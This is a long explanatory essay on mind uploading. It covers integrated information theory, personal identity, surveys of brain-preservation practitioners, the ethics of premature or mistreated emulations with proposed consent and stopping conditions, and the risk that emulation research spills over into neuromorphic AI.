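Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) don't think consciousness requires anything biological. They hold that what it is like to be a system corresponds to its cause-effect structure, the ways its physical parts constrain one another's past and future states. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how much of this structure would be lost if the system were divided into separate parts.

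Two machines can behave identically but differ in Φ. In a small example, each machine has two units, A and B, that are off (0) or on (1) and update once a second.

| | Rule for A | Rule for B | States, written AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | Take the opposite of B's last state | Copy A's last state | 00, 10, 11, 01, then 00 again |
| Machine 2 | Switch if B was on, otherwise stay the same | Take the opposite of its own last state | 00, 01, 10, 11, then 00 again |

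Both machines cycle through four states in a fixed order. If each has a lamp that lights up in the fourth state, nobody can tell the machines apart by watching the lamps. But in Machine 1, units A and B affect each other, while in Machine 2, B affects A and A never affects B. According to IIT, A and B form a single whole with nonzero Φ in Machine 1 but have zero Φ in Machine 2.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) makes the same point with three networks that each cycle through eight states. They respond identically to inputs and go through equivalent sequences of internal states, but their cause-effect structures differ, so the theory implies that their experiences differ too. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes an earlier example from IIT's supporters, with two functionally equivalent systems. The simpler one has some Φ. The other has more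 components, its signals only run forward, and its Φ is zero.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied IIT to a very simple stored-program computer that fully reproduces the function of another small system. They found that the two aren't equivalent in experience, whichever function the computer simulates. They conclude that, according to IIT, a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating her neurons, without having her experience.

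This is because IIT applies to the physical machine, not the program. Giulio Tononi, who proposed the theory, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argue in *Consciousness* (2014) that simulating a brain doesn't produce consciousness, just as simulating a giant star doesn't bend space around the computer. To find out what the computer experiences, if anything, one would have to examine how its transistors affect one another. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) predicts that a conventional computer would divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. But it also says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious as we are.

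This separates two kinds of gradual replacement that Chalmers treats alike. The cause-effect structure could survive if surgeons replace each neuron with a chip that has the same physical connections, but probably not if they send each neuron's work by radio to one shared computer. In the second case, the woman's experience might fade while she insisted that nothing had changed, an outcome that Chalmers finds very hard to believe but IIT's supporters have to accept.

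They also have to explain how anyone could tell whether the theory is right, since two systems with very different Φ can give identical reports. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) argues that more sophisticated machines won't resolve the dispute, and that theories should compete on how well they explain consciousness in humans. That is a reasonable way to test IIT against other theories of the brain, but it is less useful for uploads. A person under anaesthesia differs from a waking one in function as well as causal structure, so comparing them can't show that structure still matters when function stays the same.

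### Where fidelity stops mattering

If only living tissue can be conscious, even the most exact emulation is no closer to having experiences than a crude one. An accurate copy would still be worth having under Seth's view or IIT, but the developers would need a different machine to run it on. Seth would require the machine to be alive in some sense, while IIT's supporters would require its physical parts to affect one another much as neurons do.

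Some critics dispute all three assumptions behind uploading: that people can build realistic simulations of human brains, that those simulations would be conscious, and that the original person would survive as one. One critic considers the first two implausible and the third false. Massimo Pigliucci, in a reply to Chalmers summarised by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), also doubts that uploads would be conscious and thinks people probably wouldn't survive uploading even if the uploads were conscious. If these critics are right about survival, a better scan or a different machine would not solve the problem.

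### Whether the upload is the same person

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. On a biological view, a person survives as long as her brain or her living body does. On a psychological view, she survives if her memories, intentions and character continue, with each stage causing the next in the right way. On the closest-continuer view, associated with Robert Nozick, she is whichever later being is most closely related to her, provided the relation is close enough.

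The biological view of identity is separate from the biological view of consciousness. Someone could believe that a computer can be fully conscious and still think that a woman dies when technicians destroy her brain.

All these views are harder to defend when the original survives alongside the copy. Chalmers imagines that technicians upload a man called Dave without harming him, which leaves BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave, since he keeps the house and the friends, and that DigiDave is a newcomer with Dave's memories. But if DigiDave isn't Dave when the original survives, it is hard to see how destroying the original could turn him into Dave. That suggests destructive uploading kills the person and creates someone else.

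A closest-continuer theorist can resist this conclusion by saying that BioDave is Dave's closest continuer while he is alive, and that DigiDave is once BioDave is gone. The drawback is that DigiDave's identity depends on things that have nothing to do with him. Suppose the technicians believe they have destroyed the original brain, but it is still alive in another building. DigiDave is then not Dave, even though he is exactly as he would be if the brain had been destroyed.

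Saying that both are Dave is no easier. If BioDave and DigiDave are both Dave, then they are the same person, but one can have a toothache while the other feels fine.

The philosopher Derek Parfit answered that identity is not what matters. He considered a man whose brain is divided, with each half living on in a different body. If only one half had survived, most people would probably say the man had survived, since patients do live on after surgeons remove half the brain to treat epilepsy. It would be strange if saving the other half as well killed him. Parfit concluded that the man isn't identical to either survivor but is related to both in the way that makes survival worth wanting. He called this "relation R", and it consists mainly of psychological continuity.

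Critics point out that surgeons could never split the lower parts of a brain this way and keep both halves working, but uploading would produce the same puzzle without surgery. A more practical complaint is that relation R doesn't determine which Dave gets the house.

Keith Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, defends a related view called branching identity. One person becomes two, as a cell does when it divides, and neither is the original any more than the other. Wiley says the common argument that "you" would obviously go on looking out of your old eyes is circular, because it depends on assuming that "you" means the person in the old body. The person in the computer would remember lying down for the scan and would find that it had worked.

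Wiley adds that people don't need an unbroken sense of where they are to survive. A child who falls asleep in the car and wakes up in bed is the same child, and someone who puts on a virtual reality headset is still the same person. These examples show that a sudden change of viewpoint is harmless, but they don't show that a person can survive a change of brain, because the person keeps the same brain in each of them.

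### Gradual replacement or scan-and-copy

Chalmers also has an argument for the opposite conclusion. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work the same way. After one month, he is surely still Dave. If each month's change is too small to turn him into someone else, he is still Dave after 100 months, when none of the original brain is left. Anyone who disagrees must accept either that replacing one small piece can kill him or that he dies gradually without anyone, including Dave, noticing.

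The surgeons could then work faster and finish in hours, minutes or seconds. If Dave survives each of these faster replacements, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive an instant one, which closely resembles destructive uploading. Chalmers thinks the best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship seems to remain the same ship when sailors replace its planks one by one, while a duplicate built from scratch seems to be a new ship.

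The two arguments can't both be sound, and Chalmers isn't certain which one fails. He leans towards thinking that people survive destructive uploading, but would hesitate to try it. He would happily choose gradual uploading instead.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that there is no basis for preferring gradual replacement. They assume that both methods work perfectly and produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom. The methods then differ only in how far and how quickly they move each function.

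Distance is a poor reason for treating the methods differently, because even a device that replaces a neuron in place has to sit some 10 to 100 micrometres away from it. Wiley and Koene add up these small shifts and get hundreds or thousands of kilometres. The arithmetic is right, since 86 billion shifts of 10 micrometres come to 860 kilometres, but each shift is separate, so nothing travels that far. Their better point is that nobody can name a distance at which survival would turn into death.

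Wiley and Koene make the same point about speed. Replacing a brain's neurons over 100 days requires a rate of about 10,000 per second, and doing it in one day requires about a million per second. If the first patient survives and the second dies, there must be a speed in between at which replacement becomes fatal, or a range of speeds at which the patient partly survives, even though the finished brains are identical. They consider it simpler to suppose that speed doesn't matter.

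Their opponents can reply that identical objects may differ because of their histories, as a perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one. If being the same person depends on an unbroken physical process, two identical brains could belong to different people because only one of them developed from the original without a break. Wiley and Koene would rightly call that requirement an extra assumption with no measurable consequences, but the view that a person's history makes no difference to who she is has no measurable consequences either.

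Even if the two methods are equivalent, both may be unsafe. Someone who is sure that destructive scanning kills could accept the argument and conclude that gradual replacement kills too. For anyone who is unsure, gradual replacement still has an advantage, because it counts as survival under several different theories, while scan-and-copy counts as survival under fewer of them.

### What people in brain preservation think

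In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who preserve bodies and brains in the hope of later revival, or who support that work through research, funding or advocacy. They invited 46 people and received 22 replies between April and June 2025. They asked whether a whole brain emulation, carried out as well as possible, would count as revival for the respondent, or for someone they knew who had signed up for preservation.

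| Would emulation be revival, with continuity of experience? | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect that it would | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect that it would not | 4 | 18% |

So 73% at least leaned towards yes. With only 22 respondents, the true share could easily be anywhere from about half to nearly nine in ten, even if the sample were random. It wasn't random, because McKenzie and colleagues found the respondents through their own networks and a conference, and they say that people in the field are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists.

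Philosophers are less confident about a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a perfect duplicate from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards survival and 31% towards death. Their answers largely followed their theories of personal identity. Those who favoured a psychological view chose survival over death by 67% to 22%, while those who favoured a biological view chose death over survival by 70% to 12%. A later survey cited by McKenzie and colleagues found 35% for survival and 40% for death. These figures are a useful guide to how much experts disagree, but they can't show which answer is right.

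The uploads couldn't settle it either, because a faithful upload would repeat what the person believed before the scan. One of the 22 practitioners remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would stay enthusiastic, while that of a sceptic would be upset to learn what it was.

### Injury, death and the limits of better scans

Suppose the woman agrees to a destructive scan and something goes wrong. Whether the error has injured or killed her depends on which view of identity is correct. The table's entries apply to a conscious upload unless otherwise noted.

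| What happens | Psychological view | Biological view | Closest-continuer view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her brain is gone, and the upload is perfect | She survives | She dies | She survives |
| Her brain is gone, and the upload has lost the past year | Injury | She dies | Injury |
| Her brain is gone, and the upload has lost most of her memories and her character | She dies | She dies | She probably dies |
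| Her brain is gone, and the upload behaves perfectly but isn't conscious | She dies, on most versions | She dies | She dies, on most versions |
| Her brain is unharmed, and there is also a perfect upload | Disputed; for Parfit, what matters continues in both | She survives in her body | She survives in her body |

On the biological view, copying errors can't injure her, because she is already dead. They can only harm the new person in the computer.

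The psychological view makes the quality of the scan very important, but gives no exact point at which injury becomes death. A woman of eighty may remember nothing from when she was five, but she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being five. Few people would say that the child had died, so an upload that has lost her early childhood memories is probably injured at worst. An upload that remembers everything up to the age of twenty and nothing after it is a much harder case. The person she was at twenty seems to have come back, but without any memory of her marriage or children, and without most of her opinions.

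Lasting traits probably matter more than passing states. Zanichelli and colleagues report a common distinction between enduring identity, based on long-term memories and personality, and temporary states such as moods and the effects of hormones. By that standard, an upload that wakes listless because of a wrong dopamine setting is ill, and the operators may be able to treat it. If nobody corrects the fault, the listlessness becomes part of its character. But Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that she is her body as much as her thoughts. For her, even a perfect copy of her brain in a generic body might leave out much of what she is.

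On the closest-continuer view, running another copy can weaken an upload's claim to be the original person, however good the scan was. Suppose a person's first upload retains 90% of her memories, and a year later the operators run a better one from the same data that retains 95%. The second may have the stronger claim to be her, although the first has been living her life for a year. If the operators instead start two equally good copies at once, neither is the closest continuer.

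On branching views, it matters whether the original brain is destroyed before or after the upload starts. McKenzie and colleagues note that some supporters of emulation think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so that ending it is a death. Others think memories are what matter, and that ending a branch may be acceptable if its memories survive elsewhere. A woman who holds the first view could accept a scan that destroys her brain before the upload starts. She should refuse a plan in which she wakes up beside her upload and technicians then destroy the original, because the two would already be distinct people and destroying the original would kill one of them.

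If IIT is right, an upload could contain errors that no test of function would catch. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that even inactive elements contribute to the cause-effect structure. Neurons that don't fire therefore contribute too, and leaving out a group of them might change what the upload experiences without changing anything it says or does.

Better scans reduce the uncertainty about whether the upload works as the woman's brain did, but not about what follows from that. Suppose, with invented figures, that she gives a 90% chance that the copy will be good enough, a 70% chance that a good copy on the proposed computer would be conscious, and a 50% chance that a conscious copy would be her. Her chance of surviving is

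0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 32%.

A flawless scan would raise it only to 35%. She might gain more by waiting for gradual replacement, or by insisting on hardware whose physical connections match the brain's, which should satisfy both functionalists and IIT's supporters. Either choice would make her survival depend less on one theory being true, though neither would prove that she survives.

Refusing to upload is also a gamble. *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, an essay arguing for preserving brains for uploading, imagines people a century from now asking why their grandparents let themselves die when they could have been preserved. A one-in-three chance of surviving may well be worth taking for a woman with a month to live, but for a healthy forty-year-old the same scan risks decades of life she can expect to have anyway.

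## What uploading too early could do to the person uploaded, and when to wait

A failed upload could leave the woman worse off than dying, a possibility left out of the one-in-three chance. If a team runs an upload before anyone has shown that it is faithful enough, she could wake up in the computer confused, terrified or unable to speak, and stay that way for as long as the computer keeps running.

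No one has yet been harmed by being uploaded too early, and nobody knows whether an upload could suffer. The concern is based on known faults in brain models and on what similar damage does to living patients.

### Memory, character and mood

An upload could have two kinds of amnesia. Severed axons and wrong synaptic strengths would erase things the person knew before the scan, and faulty learning rules would stop the upload from forming new memories. Davidad expected the second kind in uploads made by any process he knew of.

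The second kind may be crueller. Suppose her new memories last ten minutes. Every ten minutes she notices that something is badly wrong and asks where her body is, and somebody has to tell her. In one day of her own time she hears the news 144 times and never gets used to it. A compassionate operator might stop telling her and put her in a simulated copy of her kitchen, but that would spare her the shock only by deceiving her about nearly everything.

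Parameters inferred from other people's brains could change the uploaded person's character by making her more like an average person. An error in modeling one chemical throughout the brain could make her colder or more anxious. She might not notice either change. The operators could adjust the model until she seemed like herself, but many different settings might achieve that, and she would have to live through the failed attempts. In *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, Sloat quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's prediction that altering emulations to imitate drugs or brain surgery would leave most of them impaired or mentally ill. Shulman was discussing attempts to raise productivity, but repairs would use the same methods.

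In a 1994 article for the magazine Extropy, Robin Hanson described "proto-uploads", brain models that are almost good enough but get important things wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion. He expected most of them to go crazy or attempt suicide. He gave no evidence for this, and the article is otherwise enthusiastic about uploads, but it is easy to see how it could happen. When something frightens a person, her brain signals the adrenal glands to release cortisol, which then acts on the brain to reduce that signal. A model of the brain alone has no adrenal glands, so its developers have to supply this feedback.

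Suppose, with invented figures, that the feedback should remove 10% of a fright's effect every minute. After an hour, only 0.9^60 ≈ 0.2% is left. If the developers set the rate at 1% a minute by mistake, 0.99^60 ≈ 55% is left. When something alarming happens every hour, the effects pile up, and just after each fright her distress reaches

1 / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 2.2 times

what a single fright should cause. It never falls below 1.2 times. Each fright begins normally, so a test lasting a few minutes could easily miss the fault.

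### Senses and speech

Hanson thought that even a good upload would go mad without some connection to the world, though very crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough to make life worth living. Signals from inside the body could be harder to get right, because leaving one out can have an effect of its own. For example, much of the feeling of needing air depends on sensors in the brainstem that respond to carbon dioxide. If the developers leave the simulated carbon dioxide level too high, the upload might feel that she is suffocating, however much she breathes.

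Running the model at the wrong speed could also isolate her. If it runs ten times faster than real time, an eight-hour night without visitors lasts more than three days for her. If it runs 65 times slower, like the fastest runs of the Digital Twin Brain, a half-hour visit from her daughter lasts about 28 seconds for her. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports a talk in which Sandberg asked whether a human emulation should have a right to live in real time.

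He also warned that an emulation might be unable to express its wishes. The software that traces neurons is most likely to lose long axons, and those that carry commands from the cortex to the brainstem and spinal cord are among the longest. An upload could therefore lose speech and movement while much of the rest of her brain still works. Some stroke patients are in this condition, fully awake but able to move little except their eyes. Doctors know to check for it, but operators who saw no output from an upload might assume that nobody was there. The obvious way to find the fault is to stimulate one region after another and see where the signal stops, which could be torture if she were awake.

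### Losing the original

Destructive scanning makes all these failures harder to undo. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg compares the procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success. The woman gives up whatever life she had left and the chance of a better scan later. If the team chose a stain that shows membranes but not receptors, no future microscope can recover the receptors from the team's images.

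How much she loses depends partly on whether the team keeps the raw images, which better software could use to retrace a broken axon. But even compressed, images of a human brain might fill 16 million terabytes or more, so a company under financial pressure would be tempted to delete them once it had a working model. Deleting them would make its tracing errors permanent.

Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that people would have a duty to look after. Researchers might be ethically forbidden to switch them off, and he was unsure whether it would be acceptable to store them while trying to build better versions.

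### What operators could do to an upload

Even a perfect upload would be at the mercy of whoever runs the computer. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, calls a person extremely vulnerable to you if only you can provide something she needs to flourish and you are free to withhold it. Young children are in roughly this position with their parents but grow out of it, whereas an upload with an adult's mind might remain in it for as long as she exists.

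Copying adds to the danger. Hanson imagined that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload might make millions more and torture them into working as slaves. He also pointed out that torturing an upload needn't leave any physical evidence.

Resetting her to a saved state could be harmful even when the operators mean well. The upload who judges an AI's answers, for example, returns to the same state before each question. If she spends one minute on each of 10 million questions, she lives through 19 years in one-minute pieces and remembers none of it. She still experiences each bad minute, even if it is later erased. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. If they are right, and each minute is slightly unpleasant, the total unpleasantness could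 be very large.

Sandberg describes some deletions as "partial deaths". An emulation that takes a risk, is destroyed and is then restored from a backup loses only the time since the backup. This seems much less bad than dying, provided that someone does restore the backup and that the restored person is the same person who took the risk.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) combines many of these harms in a story about an emulation called Emma. A company makes her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't an upload of any one person. After several million years' worth of simulated brain activity, she has only reached a state like dreaming or psychosis. Once she can think clearly, the engineers stage fake escapes to see what she would do with her freedom, then erase her memory and alter her until she makes the choices they want. For office work,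 they make her believe she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys copies of her and causes her to suffer. It deceives, brainwashes and watches her, makes her work without fair pay or free consent, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her a political voice. They don't claim that companies will typically treat emulations this way, or that ethical treatment is impossible.

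Unlike with Emma, a team uploading a particular woman can ask for her consent first. Her consent weakens the objection that creating the upload wrongs anyone, but most of the other objections remain. Some of them apply even if nobody has bad motives. For example, silencing an upload's simulated hippocampus to see whether she stops forming memories is a terrible thing to do to her, even though it is a good test of fidelity.

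### Precaution, a ban and consent

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge quotes his rule that we should assume an emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, a researcher needs as good a reason to hurt an emulated mouse as to hurt a real one. Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

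This is sensible when pain is irrelevant to the experiment, but modellers can't use a mouse that feels no pain to check whether they have modelled pain correctly, and they need to know that before they emulate a person. The precaution doesn't spare real animals either, at least at first. As Sandberg acknowledged in his talk, virtual animals can replace laboratory animals only once the emulations are accurate, and getting to that point will probably require experiments on real ones.

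The philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants research to stop much earlier. In 2003 he compared building the first conscious machines to deliberately engineering infants with mental disabilities for research. Such machines could have and experience many kinds of deficits, with nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. He later proposed a worldwide ban, initially until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it.

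Metzinger thinks a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, has states that feel bad, and experiences those states as simply real and its own, without being able to step back from them. If engineers could reliably block any one of these four conditions, they could build machines that don't suffer.

That solution is of little use for uploads. A faithful copy of a person who can suffer would meet all four requirements, and removing one would make the copy unfaithful. Removing consciousness would also defeat the purpose for anyone hoping to survive. Uploaders who accept Metzinger's argument are therefore left with the ban. It would probably also stop work on emulated mice, which is one of the few ways to find out which faults cause distress.

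Bostrom and Shulman would allow digital minds under certain conditions, which they propose very tentatively. They say nobody should use an AI for work without its informed consent if it can give it. They add that consent isn't always enough protection, because a designer can engineer a mind to give it, and because one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited class. They also want people to try not to create minds that will probably be miserable, even if those minds would endorse having been created.

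The last condition is especially useful for premature uploads. Suppose an operator raises the simulated dopamine of a frightened upload until she agrees to continue. Her agreement may be sincere, but it is poor evidence that continuing is good for her. The operator should therefore ask for consent before changing her mood or motivation, and not rely on consent given afterwards.

### Two objections

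About 60 million people die every year, so delaying a working technology by five years could deny 300 million people the chance to use it. The actual number would be far smaller, because few of them could afford uploading or would want it. Delay would also lead to deaths only after the point when uploads could have saved people.

A better version of the objection is that surgeons learn from their first patients, and good uploads may never exist unless somebody first tries making bad ones. The first person to receive a human heart transplant, in 1967, lived for 18 days, and later patients benefited from what doctors learned. But he was already dying, and he could still die after the operation. An upload who can't speak or control the computer has no way to end her life unless the operators give her one, and the comparison holds only if they do.

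The other objection is that crude models probably feel nothing. Chomanski cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, who argues that consciousness might depend on the brain's specific hardware, including how it converts information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, a crude upload can't suffer. But then the woman is dead and no conscious being has replaced her, so the objection gives a donor no reason to go ahead.

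A low chance of consciousness reduces the expected harm to test emulations, though perhaps not by enough. If each of 30,000 test runs has a 1% chance of being conscious, 300 will be conscious on average. Even crude models might suffer, since people with severe dementia or delirium think very poorly and can still be terrified. Sandberg once switched off his office computer, realised he was deleting a neural network, and wondered whether he had killed something. He decided it was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he squashed by walking, but that a sufficiently complex network might be worth caring about.

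### Deciding whether to go ahead

A team that takes these harms seriously could require the following before it scans a human:

1. *Results from smaller animals.* The team emulates worms, flies and fish, then mice, and looks for lasting distress as well as wrong behaviour. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 1 in 100 mouse emulations end up in lasting distress takes about 300 without a single case. At a dollar per neuron, mapping 300 mouse brains would cost $21 billion, and at $100 per neuron it would cost $2.1 trillion. The first human volunteers will probably have to accept weaker evidence. Thirty mice without a case would still be consistent with a rate of 10%.
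2. *A record of the person's distress.* Besides the usual tests, she records how she behaves and what her body does when she is in pain, frightened or low. Without this, nobody can tell whether an upload that seems miserable is worse off than she used to be on a bad day.
3. *Specific consent.* She agrees separately to being run, copied, altered, studied and put to work, and says what should make the operators stop. Agreeing to one of these doesn't imply agreeing to the others.
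4. *Short first runs.* The operators run the upload for a second, then ten seconds, then a minute, and look for signs of distress after each run. This won't catch slow faults, but it limits the damage from fast ones.
5. *A tested way to pause and store her.* The operators save her complete state, check that they can restore it, and set aside money to keep it.
6. *Independent testers.* These people earn the same fee whatever they find, and can order a pause without asking the company.

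The hardest question about consent is whether the woman can commit her upload to a decision she made before uploading. She might expect to panic at first, and so sign an instruction to ignore any request to stop during the first week. People sometimes make similar arrangements for their own future psychiatric treatment. But she signed without knowing what the experience would be like, and her upload may find it far worse than she imagined.

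A pause avoids most of this conflict. She could instruct the operators to try again later, but not to keep the upload running against its wishes. Pausing does little harm if the upload asked to stop in a moment of panic, since a stopped computer feels nothing, while ignoring a well-founded request could leave the upload in terror for a week. The main risk of a pause is that the upload depends on someone else to restart it. If that takes thirty years, her husband may be dead, and if the operators go bankrupt, nobody may restart it at all.

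The operators should also treat silence as a request to pause. The computer could ask the upload once every waking hour whether she wants to continue, and change which answer means yes so that a stuck reflex can't keep her running. These are some possible stopping conditions:

| What the operators see | What they do |
|---|---|
| No clear answer to the hourly question | Pause and store |
| A request to stop | Pause and store, then ask the testers to review it |
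| Distress above her worst recorded level for more than an hour of her time | Pause and look for the fault in small parts of the model |
| The next day, she can't say where she is or what she agreed to | Pause, and don't put her to work |
| An unauthorised copy on another machine | Report it, and try to find and pause the copy |

A saved state needs several backups in different places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. If each of five sites has an independent 2% chance of a theft over the storage period, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10%. Encrypting the files and dividing the key among five people, so that any three together can open them, would reduce the risk without relying on one person's honesty.

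Chomanski argues that competing institutions are more likely to protect emulations than a single central authority. That fits his definition, since an upload who can move to another provider is less dependent on the first. But an upload who can't speak can't ask to move, so outside inspection matters more for them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital mind with full access could inspect private computers, report any crime and then discard its memories of everything else. If the inspector were conscious, it would need protection too.

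### What the law covers

Existing law mainly concerns the donor. McKenzie and colleagues know of no jurisdiction where a team may begin preserving someone's brain before her legal death. They say that starting before death, as researchers routinely do with laboratory animals, would preserve the brain best but raises obvious ethical questions. A team that destructively scanned a living woman would probably be guilty of killing her, even if she had signed a consent form. No regulator has approved a preservation procedure as a medical therapy. When McKenzie and colleagues asked their 22 practitioners when a large country would first do so, eight were unsure, five guessed between 2060 and 2100, and two said never.

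The ethicists mostly discuss new laws that uploads would require. Sandberg asks whether a contract or a marriage binds every copy, and how to allocate votes when people can easily copy themselves. Bostrom and Shulman think digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. The Gizmodo article proposes a list of rights, including the right not to be shut down or altered against one's will, and warns that without preparation the first human emulation could have no legal protection. Someone uploaded too early may have a greater need for the right to be shut down on request.

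### Upload now or preserve the brain

Suppose the woman is close to death. A company can scan her brain and run an upload straight away, or a preservation provider can store her brain until uploading improves. Using invented figures, say that uploading now has a 20% chance of a good outcome, in which she is glad to be running, a 30% chance of a bad one, in which she would rather not be running, and a 50% chance that nobody wakes up. If she waits, her brain has a 20% chance of surviving storage in usable condition. An upload made from it then has a 70% chance of being good and a 5% chance of being bad.

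| Choice | Good | Bad | Nobody wakes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload now | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Preserve, with a 20% chance that storage lasts | 14% | 1% | 85% |
| Preserve, with a 50% chance that storage lasts | 35% | 2.5% | 62.5% |

Count a good outcome as +1, nobody waking up as 0, and a bad outcome as −w. If w is 0.5, a bad outcome is half as bad as a good one is good. With a 20% chance that storage lasts, the two choices are worth

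upload now: 0.20 − 0.30w

preserve: 0.14 − 0.01w

Uploading now is better only if 0.06 is more than 0.29w, so a bad outcome would have to weigh less than about a fifth as much as a good one (w below about 0.21). That might be reasonable if the worst likely result is a few dull weeks before the operators pause her. If a bad outcome is as bad as a good one is good, preservation is worth +0.13 and uploading now is worth −0.10, so she would do better to refuse both offers than to upload now.

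If storage has a 50% chance of lasting, preservation is worth 0.35 − 0.025w. It is then the better choice whatever value she gives w, even if she doesn't mind bad outcomes at all, because it gives her both a higher chance of a good outcome and a lower chance of a bad one. This is true whenever the chance that storage lasts is above 0.20/0.70, or about 29%.

She might still refuse both. In this example, preservation makes a good outcome 14 times as likely as a bad one, whatever the chance that storage lasts. If she thinks a bad outcome would be more than 14 times as bad as a good one is good, perhaps because a stolen copy could suffer for thousands of years, preservation isn't worth it either.

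Good stopping conditions strengthen the case for uploading now, because they shorten bad outcomes and so reduce w. The team could also pause a failed upload, keep the images and rebuild her when its methods improve. She would then have preserved a scan instead of a brain. The scan is easier to back up, but it will never contain anything the first team failed to measure.

The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely preservation is to work. McKenzie and colleagues asked practitioners to imagine that they, or someone they knew who had signed up, died within the next month. For each possible problem, the practitioners estimated the chance that it would prevent revival, by destroying the necessary information or in some other way, if everything else went well.

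| Problem | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Preservation is inadequate even under ideal conditions | 38% |
| She dies too far from a provider | 36% |
| The team carries out the procedure badly | 35% |
| Nobody notices the death soon enough | 34% |
| The organisation storing her fails | 33% |
| Humanity becomes extinct | 32% |
| Her brain is damaged before death | 27% |
| Nobody develops a revival method, although one is possible | 26% |
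| An official investigation of the death causes a delay | 25% |
| The process of dying does too much damage | 22% |
| Technological civilisation collapses | 22% |

Multiplying these figures wouldn't give the overall chance of success, because the problems are related, but the figures do set an upper limit. If preservation has a 38% chance of being inadequate when everything else goes well, the overall chance of success can't be above 62%. Both 20% and 50% are below that, so she can't use the survey to tell which version of the example is closer to the truth. The estimates also come from a small group of people who mostly work in the field, and nobody has revived a preserved human to check them.

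Some of the risks depend on what she does. Most practitioners thought that, even with prompt cooling, the chance that enough of a brain's structure remains to trace 95% of its synapses would fall to 50% somewhere between a few hours and a few days after the heart stops. If she arranges to die near a provider, with a team waiting, she avoids much of the risk that distance or an unnoticed death will delay preservation. The practitioners worried less about chemical decay during long storage. Sixteen of the 22 thought it likely or very likely that a well-fixed brain, kept in fixative at refrigerator temperature, would still be traceable after 50 years. She therefore has as much reason to check the provider's finances as its chemistry, because the provider has to stay in business to keep the brain stored.

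A healthy person doesn't have to choose yet. She can go on living while researchers work on emulating mice, and arrange to be preserved in case she dies before uploading is ready.

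## What early or partial uploads could do to everyone else

A healthy person who waits for better uploads risks only her own chance of being uploaded, but the research could affect people who want nothing to do with it. Early results might help AI developers build dangerous systems before anyone can upload a person, and the first uploads might be slightly inaccurate copies that are very powerful. Even uploads that work well could widen inequality or be stolen by criminals.

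### Brain mechanisms without a person

Uploading requires fast computers, brain imaging and an understanding of how neurons process signals. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon pointed out that all three would also speed up "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's mechanisms without copying any brain accurately enough to emulate it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.)

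Bostrom (2014) warned in *Superintelligence* that a push towards emulation might produce neuromorphic AI instead. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he expected a spillover into neuromorphic AI to come first, then a crude, "distorted human-ish mind", and then a faithful upload. People who worry about this spillover think neuromorphic AI could be the worst of the options, because it might be as tangled as a brain, and so hard to give any chosen goal, yet lack the compassion that a copied person would probably keep.

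Many of the same people would like uploads to come first. Salamon's *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reported an informal poll at a workshop of the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority of those polled thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. According to one account of workshops held after a Summit, everyone there wanted uploads first, but nobody saw how to develop them without producing dangerous neuromorphic AI along the way.

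The strictest opponents of emulation research argue that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem does harm and only finishing it does good. Suppose an upload needs ten mechanisms and a team has worked out nine. The team can't upload anyone, but one of the nine may be the rule by which a neuron changes over hours as it learns. An AI company could try that rule in an artificial network without the other eight. At least one company, Flourish, has reportedly raised $500 million and hopes to discover the brain's core algorithm.

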